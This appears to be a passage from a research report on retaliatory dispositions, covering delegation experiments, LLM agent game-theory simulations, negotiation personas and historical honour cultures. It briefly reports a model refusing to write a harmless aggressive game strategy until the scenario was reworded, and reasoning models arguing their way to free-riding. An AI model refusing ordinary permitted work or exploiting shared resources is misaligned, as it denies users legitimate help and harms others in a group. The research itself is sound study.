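Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, got a very different result from 180 people in Tilburg. The agents were also people, and each principal set how their agent's pay depended on both principals' earnings. The settings ranged from paying the agent only for what the other principal earned to deducting half a point for every point the other principal earned.

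In one version of the game, as in the duopoly, an agent wanted to do less if it expected its rival to do more. Principals chose some degree of hostility in 73.6% of cases, and their most common choice was the most hostile setting. They earned 64.5 points on average, less than the 73.5 that theory predicts when agents pursue only their own principals' earnings. This is the clearest case of the dilemma in these experiments, although the 73.5 was not measured in a separate group that played without delegates.

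Principals also gave their agents more hostile incentives than they should have. Potters and Yang estimated how agents actually responded to their settings and calculated what two principals who understood this would choose. These principals would make their agents count each point the rival earned as a loss of about 0.14 points. The average setting in the experiment was equivalent to about 0.28, almost exactly what theory predicts for perfectly self-interested agents. But the real agents competed harder than their pay gave them reason to, which made extra hostility less useful.

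In the other version, greater effort by one agent encouraged the other to make more effort too. In theory, principals should choose friendly agents and earn 67.2 points each, compared with 44.4 if they leave their agents' incentives alone. But they chose hostile settings in about 60% of cases and earned only 44.6. Potters and Yang note that the agents were already friendlier than their pay gave them reason to be, so principals had less reason to make them friendly. Even so, the principals could have raised their earnings by half. People who can adjust an agent's temperament may not find the setting that benefits everyone, even when self-interest should, in theory, lead them to it.

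The agents in weaker positions also resisted hostile rivals in this experiment, but not enough to make hostility clearly unprofitable. Potters and Yang give this as a likely reason why their result differed from Huck and colleagues'. Potters and Yang's principals could also choose any degree of hostility, while the Berlin owners had only one aggressive contract available.

The type of contract may matter too. In a 2016 experiment, Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues let owners reward managers either for a mixture of profit and revenue or for doing well compared with the rival firm. Owners chose the second contract more often. Managers responded to that contract in the expected direction but tended to produce more than predicted, while owners weighted their managers' goals less sharply than is optimal in theory.

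Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that owners choose such contracts because rivals can see them. Potters and Yang cite a 2018 study by Matthew Bloomfield of executive pay in industries where firms compete on quantity. Pay based on revenue became more common as these industries grew more concentrated, but only after firms had to disclose what they paid executives. This fits strategic delegation, but cause and effect are hard to separate because executive pay can also affect how an industry competes.

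### Refusing when only the refuser loses

The managers in Berlin accepted lower pay to resist a rival, but the experiment doesn't show whether anger made them do it. According to Pinker, anger works as a commitment only if people act on it without calculating what revenge will achieve. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) tested this by making revenge impossible. In its "impunity game", a responder who refused an offer lost her own share, but the proposer kept his.

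In the standard ultimatum game, 60 to 70% of responders refused unfair offers. In the impunity game, 30 to 40% still refused, although refusing only made them poorer and the division more unequal. About as many refused when the proposer would never find out, so these responders couldn't have been trying to punish the proposer, even out the shares or send a message. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that anger or moral disgust leads people to ignore the immediate consequences, which helps them behave consistently and, over time, become known for it.

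A refusal that hurts nobody else isn't vindictive as defined here. But if some people refuse unfair offers regardless of what refusing achieves, their anger can serve as a commitment to refuse.

Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, found far fewer of these people. The researchers worried that responders in earlier studies might have expected different offers in the two games, or doubted that preset offers came from a real person. In their experiment, live proposers chose between an even split and keeping 80%, without knowing which game they were in. Each person played 48 games with anonymous partners. Responders refused 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game.

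Yet the responders reported more anger in the impunity game, where they hardly ever refused. Buskens and colleagues also recorded activity in people's frowning muscles. Unfair offers made people frown, but frowning didn't predict whether they would refuse. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making* (2015) also reports that people refused unequal offers more often when refusing could hurt the proposer. Other studies disagree, so it is unsettled how often people refuse out of anger alone.

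The result from Buskens and colleagues is evidence against uncontrollable anger, but good evidence of vindictiveness. Proposers learned only their total earnings, after all 48 games, so responders couldn't build a reputation or teach anyone a lesson. Responders still gave up money in a third of the cases where this would hurt someone who had treated them unfairly, and mostly took the money when refusing it wouldn't hurt that person. An agent could have the same disposition without anything like rage if it consistently valued harming those who wronged it.

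However, a one-in-three chance of refusal is slightly too low to deter greed. Suppose there are 100 points to divide and responders always accept an even split. A proposer who knew he was playing the ultimatum game would average about 53 points by asking for 80, compared with 50 for the even split. He would earn more by splitting evenly only if more than 37.5% of responders refused the uneven split.

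### Handing decisions to software

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people who delegated to a machine avoided punishment more easily than people who delegated to another person. We might expect the opposite if people spare a greedy proposer because they don't want to hurt his delegate, since a software delegate has no pay to lose.

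Their own experiments involved 460 people in groups of four. Each person started with 40 coins, worth £4, and the group had ten rounds to put 80 coins into a shared account. If it fell short, the members had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. If everyone gave 20 coins, each person kept 20, which was also what they would keep on average if nobody gave anything. Some people decided for themselves in each round. Others programmed an agent in advance to respond to what the rest of the group gave, and couldn't change it until the game was over. Everyone then played a second game, which they hadn't been told about, and those with agents could reprogram them first.

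When people could give only 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, groups with agents contributed more than groups without them, averaging about 92 coins in the first game and 80 in the second, but they didn't reach the target more often. When people could also give 1 or 3 coins, 91% of the groups without agents succeeded, and groups with agents did significantly worse. Some agents brought their groups close to the target, but nobody could correct a small programming error during the game.

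When players could choose from only three amounts, those who played for themselves and failed in the first game because others gave too little tended to give up in the second. Those who used agents kept contributing, even though they had experienced more failure and inequality in the first game. Programming an agent in advance, without being able to intervene later, may therefore make people less inclined to retaliate. But the only way to retaliate in this game was to stop contributing, which hurt the whole group, so the experiment doesn't show how people would program an agent that could punish one person.

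Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied AI delegates in bargaining by having 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person was told privately what each colour was worth to them. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" commented on the player's own plans, and a "delegate" made moves that the player couldn't veto. Players chose each turn whether to use the AI, and the others couldn't see whether they had.

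Groups did best when they had access to AI delegates, and even people who never used one for their own offers seemed to benefit. On a scale where 1 is the most the whole group could gain, these non-users averaged 0.218, people who used the delegate averaged 0.201, and people in an earlier experiment without AI averaged 0.179. Non-users may have benefited because the AI proposed larger and more valuable trades, which improved the offers available to everyone.

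The evidence for this benefit is weak. The difference for non-users wasn't statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, and neither was the improvement for groups as a whole. People also chose whether to use the delegate, so the non-users may just have been better bargainers. The results from the advisor games support that explanation. Players in those games accepted about as many good trades proposed with AI help, but non-users did no better than people without AI.

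Neither experiment tested a vindictive delegate. Zhu and colleagues gave everyone the same AI, which was designed to find profitable trades, so a benefit to non-users in their game doesn't suggest that non-users would benefit from agents that harm anyone who refuses them. Players also couldn't see who was using AI, so a delegate couldn't win concessions through a reputation for toughness. The rigid programs in Terrucha and colleagues' experiments suggest a further risk. A small error in one of those programs could leave a group a few coins short, but the same kind of error in an agent built to punish could start a fight that neither user wanted.

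It is also unclear how many people would accept a delegate they couldn't overrule. After playing all three games, 44% of Zhu and colleagues' participants said they would choose the advisor next time, and 19% said they would choose the delegate. Many of those who preferred the advisor said they wanted to stay in control. But a vindictive agent's commitment to rejecting low offers is weaker if the user can step in and accept them.

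## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Experimenters have told AI agents to be aggressive, selfish, competitive or angry, and have let them pay to punish each other. None of these traits is quite a vindictive disposition, since an aggressive agent may attack unprovoked and a selfish one behaves much like one given no such instruction. But the experiments can measure what a principal earns when only its own agent is tough, only the rival's is, or both are, and those payoffs determine which adoption game the principals are playing. The experiments offer less evidence about deterrence, because in most of them an agent learns the other's disposition only by interacting with it.

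### Aggressive and cooperative strategies under selection

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had two language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round has the same payoffs as Ao and Wu's example: 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. A match lasts 1,000 rounds. The models wrote their strategies in ordinary language, and ChatGPT-4o then turned them into programs. The researchers chose this method because language models that pick one move at a time often miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves.

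Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in response to each of three prompts. The default prompt describes the game and asks for a strategy. The refine prompt also asks the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy. The prose prompt describes a realistic situation with the same structure as the game, such as a trade negotiation, and the model then adapts its plan for that situation to the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the situation involved academic scientists sharing their findings, but it complied when the researchers changed the scientists to commercial engineers.

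The strategies then competed in simulated populations of 12 agents. Each agent had one attitude and drew a random strategy with that attitude for each match. After all the agents had played each other, the simulation picked one to copy, favouring those that earned more, and the copy replaced an agent picked at random. This continued until all 12 agents had the same attitude. If attitude did not affect earnings, each attitude would take over as often as its starting share, so four aggressive agents out of 12 would take over in a third of runs. Aggressive agents took over in only 4 to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt.

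Aggression did badly because the other agents retaliated. Most cooperative and neutral strategies start by cooperating and then roughly copy the opponent's last move. With the default prompt, an aggressive ChatGPT-4o strategy averages 2.09 per round against a cooperative one, which averages 1.55, while two cooperative strategies playing each other average 3.00 each. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent gains more than it loses by retaliating this way, so the retaliation is ordinary reciprocity.

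### The newer models' payoffs as an adoption game

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and ran 500 simulations for each condition. The table shows the average payoff per round for some of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

| Model and prompt | Both cooperative | Aggressive agent facing a cooperative one | Cooperative agent facing an aggressive one | Both aggressive |
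|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 2.98 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refine | 3.00 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 2.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 2.57 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prose | 2.98 | 1.97 | 1.70 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, default | 3.00 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.02 |

Suppose two principals each choose a cooperative or an aggressive agent, and both agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt. If both agents are cooperative and one principal switches to an aggressive agent, that principal's payoff drops from 2.98 to 1.89. If the rival's agent is aggressive, a principal earns 1.89 with a cooperative agent and 1.00 with an aggressive one. Choosing an aggressive agent lowers a principal's payoff whichever agent the rival chooses, so there is no social dilemma in this case.

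The same is true of nine of the 12 combinations, although in a few of them the choice hardly matters once the rival is aggressive. The other three are stag hunts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the prose prompt, a principal facing a cooperative agent does best to cooperate, which earns 2.57 instead of 1.80. A principal facing an aggressive agent does best to be aggressive too, which earns 1.29 instead of 0.99. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the prose prompt has the same structure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the refine prompt does too, by a tiny margin. The older models' payoffs with the default prompt also formed stag hunts.

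None of the 12 is a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, because a lone aggressor always earns less than it would by cooperating. This counts against the claim that an agent gains by being the only tough one, but only for interactions of this kind. When a purchasing agent demands $70,000 of a $100,000 saving, the other side can give way and still keep $30,000. But a player who keeps cooperating against constant defection gets 0 a round and would get 1 by defecting too, so a plain agent has no reason to make the concession that a tough agent relies on.

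The harm from universal aggression also varies widely. Two aggressive Claude strategies written with the default prompt defect in every round and get 1.00 each. After the model criticises and rewrites them, they get 2.43. Willis and colleagues found the same effect in ChatGPT-4o and explained that the rewritten aggressive strategies cooperate more.

### When aggression is common or agents make mistakes

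Zúñiga Bolívar also ran populations that started with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. In some runs, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite. This table shows how often aggressive agents took over.

| Model and prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 4 of 12, with mistakes | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
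| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refine | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prose | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, default | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Average of all 12 combinations | 13% | 29% | 42% | 65% |

An aggressive majority matters most in the stag hunts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the prose prompt, and leaving out neutral agents for simplicity, seven aggressive agents out of 12 average 1.52 per round, while the cooperative agents average 1.56. With eight aggressive agents, the aggressive average is 1.47 and the cooperative average is 1.42. The starting population is therefore just past the point where aggressive agents begin to outscore cooperative ones. The gap is so small that luck mostly decides the result, which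 is why the fraction of runs in which aggression took over was close to its starting share of the population. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the default prompt, eight aggressive agents average 1.32 and the cooperative agents average 2.19, so cooperative agents usually recover from being a small minority.

Mistakes made aggressive takeovers more common in all 12 combinations. When two agents copy each other's last move, one accidental defection can start a long exchange of retaliation. In the earlier experiment, mistakes cut the average payoff of two cooperative Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategies from 2.99 to 2.07. Willis and colleagues also suggest that mistakes can hide aggression, because when they are common, a defection after a run of cooperation may be accidental and the case for retaliating is weaker.

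When the majority was aggressive and there were mistakes, aggression took over in 65% of runs on average, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. So mistakes mostly remove the disadvantage of aggression. Only three combinations, all with Gemini models, went above 67%.

Zúñiga Bolívar found that the company behind a model was the best predictor of the outcome. Of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most aggressive and GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative. But each company's own model coded its strategies, so some of the difference may be due to programming ability. The experiment also used only one set of strategies per model. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) also found Google's models more aggressive than OpenAI's, in tournaments with a different design.

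### Hundreds of users in larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a much gloomier result in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that plays games in groups of four or 64. A user picks one of three models and tells it to be "collective" or "selfish", using a range of synonyms. The model writes a strategy and turns it into code.

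After playing several games, each user compares results with one other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50% if both did equally well and rises to 73% if the other user did better by the largest margin the game allows. Users also occasionally switch model or attitude at random. The researchers ran this process for 2,000 generations with three games. In the first, players contribute to a public good. In the second, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much. The table gives the final share of collective users and the welfare they achieved, on a scale from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

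| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension between the two sets of results but doesn't resolve it. A difference between models can't fully explain it, because GPT-5.4 Mini took part in both experiments. It was the most cooperative of the four models in the two-player game, but in groups of 64, its selfish version made up 65% of the population in the public-good game and 80% in the disaster game.

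Group size is a better explanation, because a contributor to the public-good game gives up more in a larger group. Each player can keep one unit or contribute it, and a contributed unit is doubled and shared equally among the whole group. A contributor in a group of four gets back half a unit and so gives up half, while one in a group of 64 gets back 0.03 and gives up 0.97.

Retaliation also gets weaker as the group grows. In a group of four, if one other player responds to a free-rider by withholding a contribution, the free-rider loses the half unit he gained. In a group of 64, 31 players must withhold contributions to cancel his gain, and they hurt every contributor as much as they hurt him. They also can't identify him, because players see only how many people cooperated in the previous round. In a two-player game, retaliation always falls on the player who defected.

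The researchers suggest that size also matters because, when groups are small, a few will by chance consist entirely of collective users, who do so well that others copy them. If half of all users are collective, on average one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

Willis and colleagues compared the two group sizes using the same models and imitation rules, so the evidence on the effect of size is fairly strong. They kept players anonymous throughout, so the role of anonymity is inferred from how the games work. The simulation also leaves out brand loyalty and the effort of switching assistants.

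The selfish assistants in this experiment are close to plain agents, so the collapse doesn't show vindictiveness spreading. A vindictive disposition probably wouldn't help an agent much in such a group, since the agent couldn't tell whom to punish and the others wouldn't know to fear it. If agents could identify free-riders and punish them, being willing to do so at a loss to themselves might help the group, as it did when vindictive agents prevented encroachment.

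### Paying to punish

In public-good experiments with groups of four people, each given 20 tokens per round, letting players spend tokens to punish others raised contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to 15. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the same kind of game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of language models that anyone can download. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and punishers were anonymous to their targets.

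Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. Final contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with it than without it. One reason is that three of the six models tended to punish the players who contributed most, which gave everyone a reason to contribute less. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to punish low contributors, but its contributions still fell from 8.0 tokens to 7.5.

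People who are punished for free-riding sometimes retaliate in the next round, but in Teo's experiment, how much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relationship to how much it dealt out in the next. The models were all small and from one family, so more capable ones might target punishment better. If they don't, a group whose agents are willing to punish at a loss could incur those losses without getting any deterrence.

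Better reasoning may not solve this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had various language models play a public-good game with costly sanctions, according to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). Conventional models contributed 69 to 94% of what they could, while models trained to reason at length before answering contributed 27 to 63% and explicitly reasoned their way towards free-riding.

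Some models seem to punish more than people do, even without being told to. *Outraged AI* (2025) compares how people, GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models behaved when they could pay to punish an unfair split of 30 units. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often overall, and the price affected their decisions less. Their rate of punishment jumped when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed about the same up to 20:10.

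An agent like this treats a 47% share as unfair almost as readily as a one-third share. If it behaved the same way in business, a firm could end up with a somewhat vindictive negotiator without having chosen that trait and without its rivals knowing about it.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test of retaliation over several rounds. The game works like the duopoly described earlier, with each agent earning its own output × (15 − total output). The agent was producing 3.75, the level that maximizes joint profit, when the experimenters raised its rival's output to 5.625. The agent's most profitable response was about 4.7, but it produced 5, which lowered its own profit by about 0.1 and its rival's by about 1.8 compared with that response. The paper treats this as punishment. However, 5 is also what each side would produce in ordinary competition, so the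 agent may simply have stopped cooperating. When the rival then cut its output to 2.5 as an apology, the agent immediately returned to 3.75. An agent that forgives so quickly is much less likely to get stuck in a costly conflict.

### Competitive and angry negotiators

Tough agents do better in bargaining. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) had six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, haggle over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each agent had one of six personas or none. The table shows each persona's average price as seller and as buyer, across all opponents.

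| Persona | Average price as seller | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 46.38 |
| None | 47.54 | 50.99 |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 52.39 |

Competitive agents got better prices as both buyers and sellers, and sellers did best when they were competitive or cunning and the buyer was cooperative or altruistic. If the effects of the two sides' personas add up, these averages imply a price of about 49 when neither side has a persona, 58 when only the seller is competitive, 45 when only the buyer is, and 53 when both are. Each side would therefore gain by becoming competitive whatever the other did, but most of the gain would disappear once both had done so. This matches the worry about vindictive agents and is the opposite of the result in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

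Whether both sides would lose depends on how often two competitive agents fail to agree. Jeon and colleagues count failed talks together with sales at exactly 50, and competitive sellers had only nine such results in 249 negotiations. Even if all nine were failed talks with competitive buyers, who were probably about a seventh of their opponents, those pairs would have failed only about a quarter of the time. By the rough estimate above, they would have to fail about two thirds of the time before either side would do better without a persona against a competitive rival.

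In *AgreeMate*, Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024) measured agreement rates for a small Llama model with aggressive, fair and passive personas. An aggressive buyer and a fair seller agreed 85% of the time, and a fair buyer and an aggressive seller 78%, so one-sided aggression didn't ruin many deals. Two passive agents agreed only 64% of the time, because they tended to keep talking without settling. In a sample conversation, two aggressive agents bargaining over a $12 phone charger came within 25 cents of each other and then moved apart, but one conversation is little evidence of how often this happens. A sample conversation between an aggressive buyer and a passive seller also ended without a deal.

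Refusal was much more common in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), in which carriers negotiate with a broker over the price of moving freight. Two tough personas had the lowest agreement rates and the longest talks. They open with demands near the top of the range and are told to walk out after eight or nine rounds. Cooperative carriers reached a deal 99.7% of the time.

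Those instructions were a weak commitment. With one of the tough personas, carriers that ran on a language model reached a deal 63% of the time, while carriers that followed the same persona as a fixed program did so only 4.4% of the time. The language models sometimes kept negotiating when they should have left. This saved deals, but the broker also got better prices from them than from the fixed programs. A user who wants an agent that will walk out may therefore do better with a simple program than with a language model given a persona. The fixed program also shows how many deals such a commitment can lose when the other side doesn't give way.

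*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) comes closest to testing the theory that anger works as a threat. It assigns an emotion to either the buyer or the seller and records how far the seller lowers the price and whether the two agree. Anger produced the largest concessions and the lowest agreement rates, and angry buyers rarely reached a deal. Happy buyers had the highest agreement rates and got the smallest concessions. An angry face also won better offers in Reed and DeScioli's experiment, but the anger was acted. In a language model, the instruction to be angry apparently affects both how the agent talks and what it will accept, so the principal loses most of the deals that the concessions were supposed to improve.

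A large competition between negotiating agents had a similar result. People submitted written instructions for the agents, and the organisers scored each set for dominance and warmth. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but created less value jointly with the other side. Warmth was crucial to success. The advantage of dominance applies only to completed deals, so it overstates what a principal can expect if dominant agents also fail to reach some deals.

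### Agents that revise their own rules

In the experiments so far, a person or an imitation rule chose each agent's disposition. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) lets agents change their own. The simulation has 100 farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm must trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm has a constitution, a short list of written principles that a language model (OpenAI's gpt-6-luna) reads before every decision. A farm can send its beer to humans or invest it in expansion. In each round, 40 farms die, and the farms that invested most are the most likely to take over their places and pass on their constitutions. Every farm then revises its constitution based on its results, and some principles are also rewritten at random.

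Sending beer to humans slows a farm's growth, so competition favors farms that send less. Chassang tries to counter this with farms that refuse to trade with selfish partners. Each farm can read its partner's constitution before trading. Refusing leaves both sides without beer, so these farms harm a wrongdoer at a loss to themselves, under a rule the wrongdoer can see. This makes them closer to vindictive agents than the agents in the other experiments, although they retaliate on behalf of humans.

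All the starting constitutions require farms to send humans at least half their beer, with one exception described below. "Altruists" trade with anyone. "Enforcers" refuse partners who don't commit to sharing at least 40%. "Norm enforcers" also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves. "Pragmatic" norm enforcers apply these restrictions only while average sharing is above 40%, and their minimum share for humans drops to 30% when the partner doesn't share. Each figure in the table is an average over ten runs of 100 rounds.

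| Starting constitution | Average share sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers lost almost a quarter of their trades and produced 23% less beer than altruists. This was pure waste for the farms, but humans received 46% more beer. Whether this outcome is better depends on whose payoff counts, as it did when aggressive managers in the duopoly made buyers better off. Norm enforcers followed a stricter rule than enforcers and refused far more trades, but humans got hardly any more beer.

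A simple version of the model shows why enforcement eventually fails. Suppose a population contains only selfish farms and norm enforcers, each type trades only with its own kind, and enforcers give half their beer to humans. If a share u of farms is selfish, a selfish farm finds a trading partner with probability u and invests everything it makes. An enforcer finds a partner with probability 1 − u and invests half of what it makes. Enforcers therefore grow faster only if (1 − u)/2 is greater than u, that is, if fewer than a third of farms are selfish.

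A few selfish newcomers die out, but chance can push their share past a third, and enforcers have a much harder time recovering from a small minority. Under Chassang's formula, in a population of ten, a single selfish farm is 512 times as likely to take over from enforcers as a single enforcer is to take over from selfish farms. The pragmatic version avoids much of this disadvantage by not punishing or sharing when it is outnumbered. In theory, it can last if mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions. In the simulation, sharing still declined but stayed higher throughout than under the other constitutions.

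Chassang sped up the process with very high rates of death and mutation, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to how long a real population would take. The results also depend on agents being able to read each other's constitutions. Chassang accepts that outsiders may struggle to check whether an agent applies its constitution to each decision.

The simulation gives some evidence that agents under competitive pressure rarely take up costly retaliation by themselves. Farms that began as altruists revised their rules for 100 rounds and still completed 99% of their trades, so they hardly ever learned to refuse a partner. But farms that began with a rule for refusing partners tended to keep it. Many were still turning down trades at the end of the simulation, even though they had largely stopped sharing with humans, which the refusals were meant to support.

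## Historical cases: feuds, duelling and automatic nuclear retaliation

Chassang's farms kept refusing partners after the refusals had stopped achieving much. Some human societies have likewise kept revenge as a duty long after the conditions that made it useful had gone. Feuds, duels and a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation are the closest we have to field evidence on what happens when many parties adopt retaliatory dispositions, and what makes them stop.

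### Why herders take offence

In an honour culture, a man who lets an insult pass loses standing. Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024) describe places where men needed a reputation for quick retaliation to deter thieves. Herders are especially exposed, because a thief can take most of a family's wealth in one night. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen used this idea to explain violence in the American South, where herders from Scotland, Ulster and the north of England had settled far from reliable law enforcement.

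A family that fights over a stolen cow can easily lose more than the cow is worth. *Honor and Violence* (Thrasher and Handfield, 2018) explains why families fight anyway, using a model economists developed for price wars. A challenger can leave a family alone or encroach on it, and if he encroaches, the family can fight or give way. Suppose the family gets 0.5 if left alone, 0 if it gives way and −1 if it fights. The challenger gains 0.5 if the family gives way and loses 0.5 if it fights, so he stays away if he thinks a fight is more likely than not.

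A few families are tough and prefer fighting to giving way, but nobody can tell which. If a weak family fights, others remain unsure whether it is tough, but if it gives way even once, it can expect a challenge at every opportunity. On this account, a family has honour as long as it has not yet proved weak. Fighting loses a weak family 1 now, but it gains 0.5 for each later challenge it deters, so fighting is worthwhile if it deters at least three. Weak families therefore behave like tough ones until they expect few further challenges.

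A family that calculates like this is a reciprocator, because it expects to recover what it loses. But each relative may still leave the revenge to the others, and Thrasher and Handfield, like Friedman and Singh, argue that groups overcome this by lowering the standing of those who hold back. Among the Pathans of Afghanistan, every member of the tribe has a duty to ostracise a man who breaks the code. Some men take revenge reluctantly because they fear disgrace more than the fight.

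### Whether universal readiness to fight means more fighting

*Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (McElreath, 2003) adds reputation to the hawk-dove game, biologists' version of Chicken. Players who take account of each other's reputations do well when the prize is large compared with the harm from losing a fight, communities are stable and reputations are well known. People may then be more willing to fight but do so less often. Similarly, in the simulations in *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, most of the violent agents never have to fight. However, these simulations assume that everyone knows who is ready to fight, even if that person never has.

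In 2016, psychologists simulated what happens when the police are unreliable. Aggressive agents attacked anyone who seemed weaker. Honour agents always fought back, "rational" agents fought back only against opponents they thought weaker than themselves, and a fourth type responded by calling the police. Honour agents did well when the police seldom came, but both they and the aggressive agents almost disappeared once the police came more than half the time.

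With weak policing, the mix of agents in the population cycled. Aggressive agents spread until honour agents beat them back. Rational agents then replaced the honour agents, since there were few aggressors left to deter, and this let the aggressors return. When the researchers removed honour agents from the simulation, aggressors took over completely wherever policing was weak. Having no vindictive agents was therefore worse than having some, as in the earlier example of encroachment. However, the simulation's rules favour this result, because an agent that called the police in vain lost both strength and reputation.

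### The evidence from the American South

Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, tried to observe the disposition directly in white male students at the University of Michigan. An accomplice bumped into some of the students in a corridor and called them an "asshole". In one experiment, a second accomplice, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighed 250 pounds, then walked straight towards each student, with room for only one of them to pass. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was 108 inches away, while those who had been insulted waited until he was 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to Northerners.

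The other results were less clear. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) notes that insulted Southerners were not significantly angrier than insulted Northerners. The insulted Southerners wrote more violent endings to a story in the first experiment, but the second experiment used different stories and found no such effect. The critique describes the corridor result as the only statistically clear one and mentions no known attempt to replicate it. Cohen and colleagues also widened their definition of a Southerner in later experiments to find enough participants, although they argue that this should have made differences harder to detect.

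Even the corridor result isn't quite evidence of vindictiveness, because the man in the way hadn't insulted anybody. The researchers expected insults to have more effect in front of witnesses, but on most measures they didn't. That fits anger that doesn't depend on an audience better than a calculated defence of reputation.

The homicide data are more informative. According to Cohen and colleagues, white men in the South kill more often than those in the North in arguments and other conflicts, but not during robberies or burglaries. They concede that evidence also supports explanations based on heat, poverty and slavery. For *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from a fictitious job applicant who had killed someone in a conflict over honour. Companies in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North, though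 Replication Index notes that some of the differences in this research weren't statistically significant.

In *A History of Violence*, Grosjean (2014) tests whether weak institutions explain the pattern. Southern counties where the Scots-Irish share of the population was one percentage point higher in 1790 have about 25% more homicides by white offenders today. This holds after she accounts for poverty, inequality, education and slavery. The link appears only where institutions were historically weak, which she measures by when a county was incorporated and by newspaper circulation, both rough proxies for law enforcement. But she finds that violence isn't higher in badly governed places where few Scots-Irish settled, which suggests that weak institutions alone don't cause it.

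A basic weakness of comparing North and South is that the possible causes tend to occur together. Linquist makes this criticism in *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?* and instead uses records of many societies, finding that aggressive responses to insult are more common among herders than among farmers. He also describes Robert Edgerton's research on four East African peoples, each with both herding and farming communities. Herders from different peoples had many similar values and differed predictably from the farmers. *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, by Cao, Enke and colleagues, finds that across the world the descendants of herders have more conflicts and are more likely to be involved in retaliatory ones.

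It is much harder to tell whether revenge benefited the families who took it, because records show the killings but not the thefts that a family's reputation prevented. According to figures Grosjean cites, the Scots-Irish were less than 4% of the population of New England and Virginia between 1676 and 1800, but 18% of those who committed homicide. In 65% of their killings, the victim was also Scottish or Irish, so much of the harm fell on people who shared the disposition. If one man gave up revenge, he would still have had to live among neighbours who hadn't.

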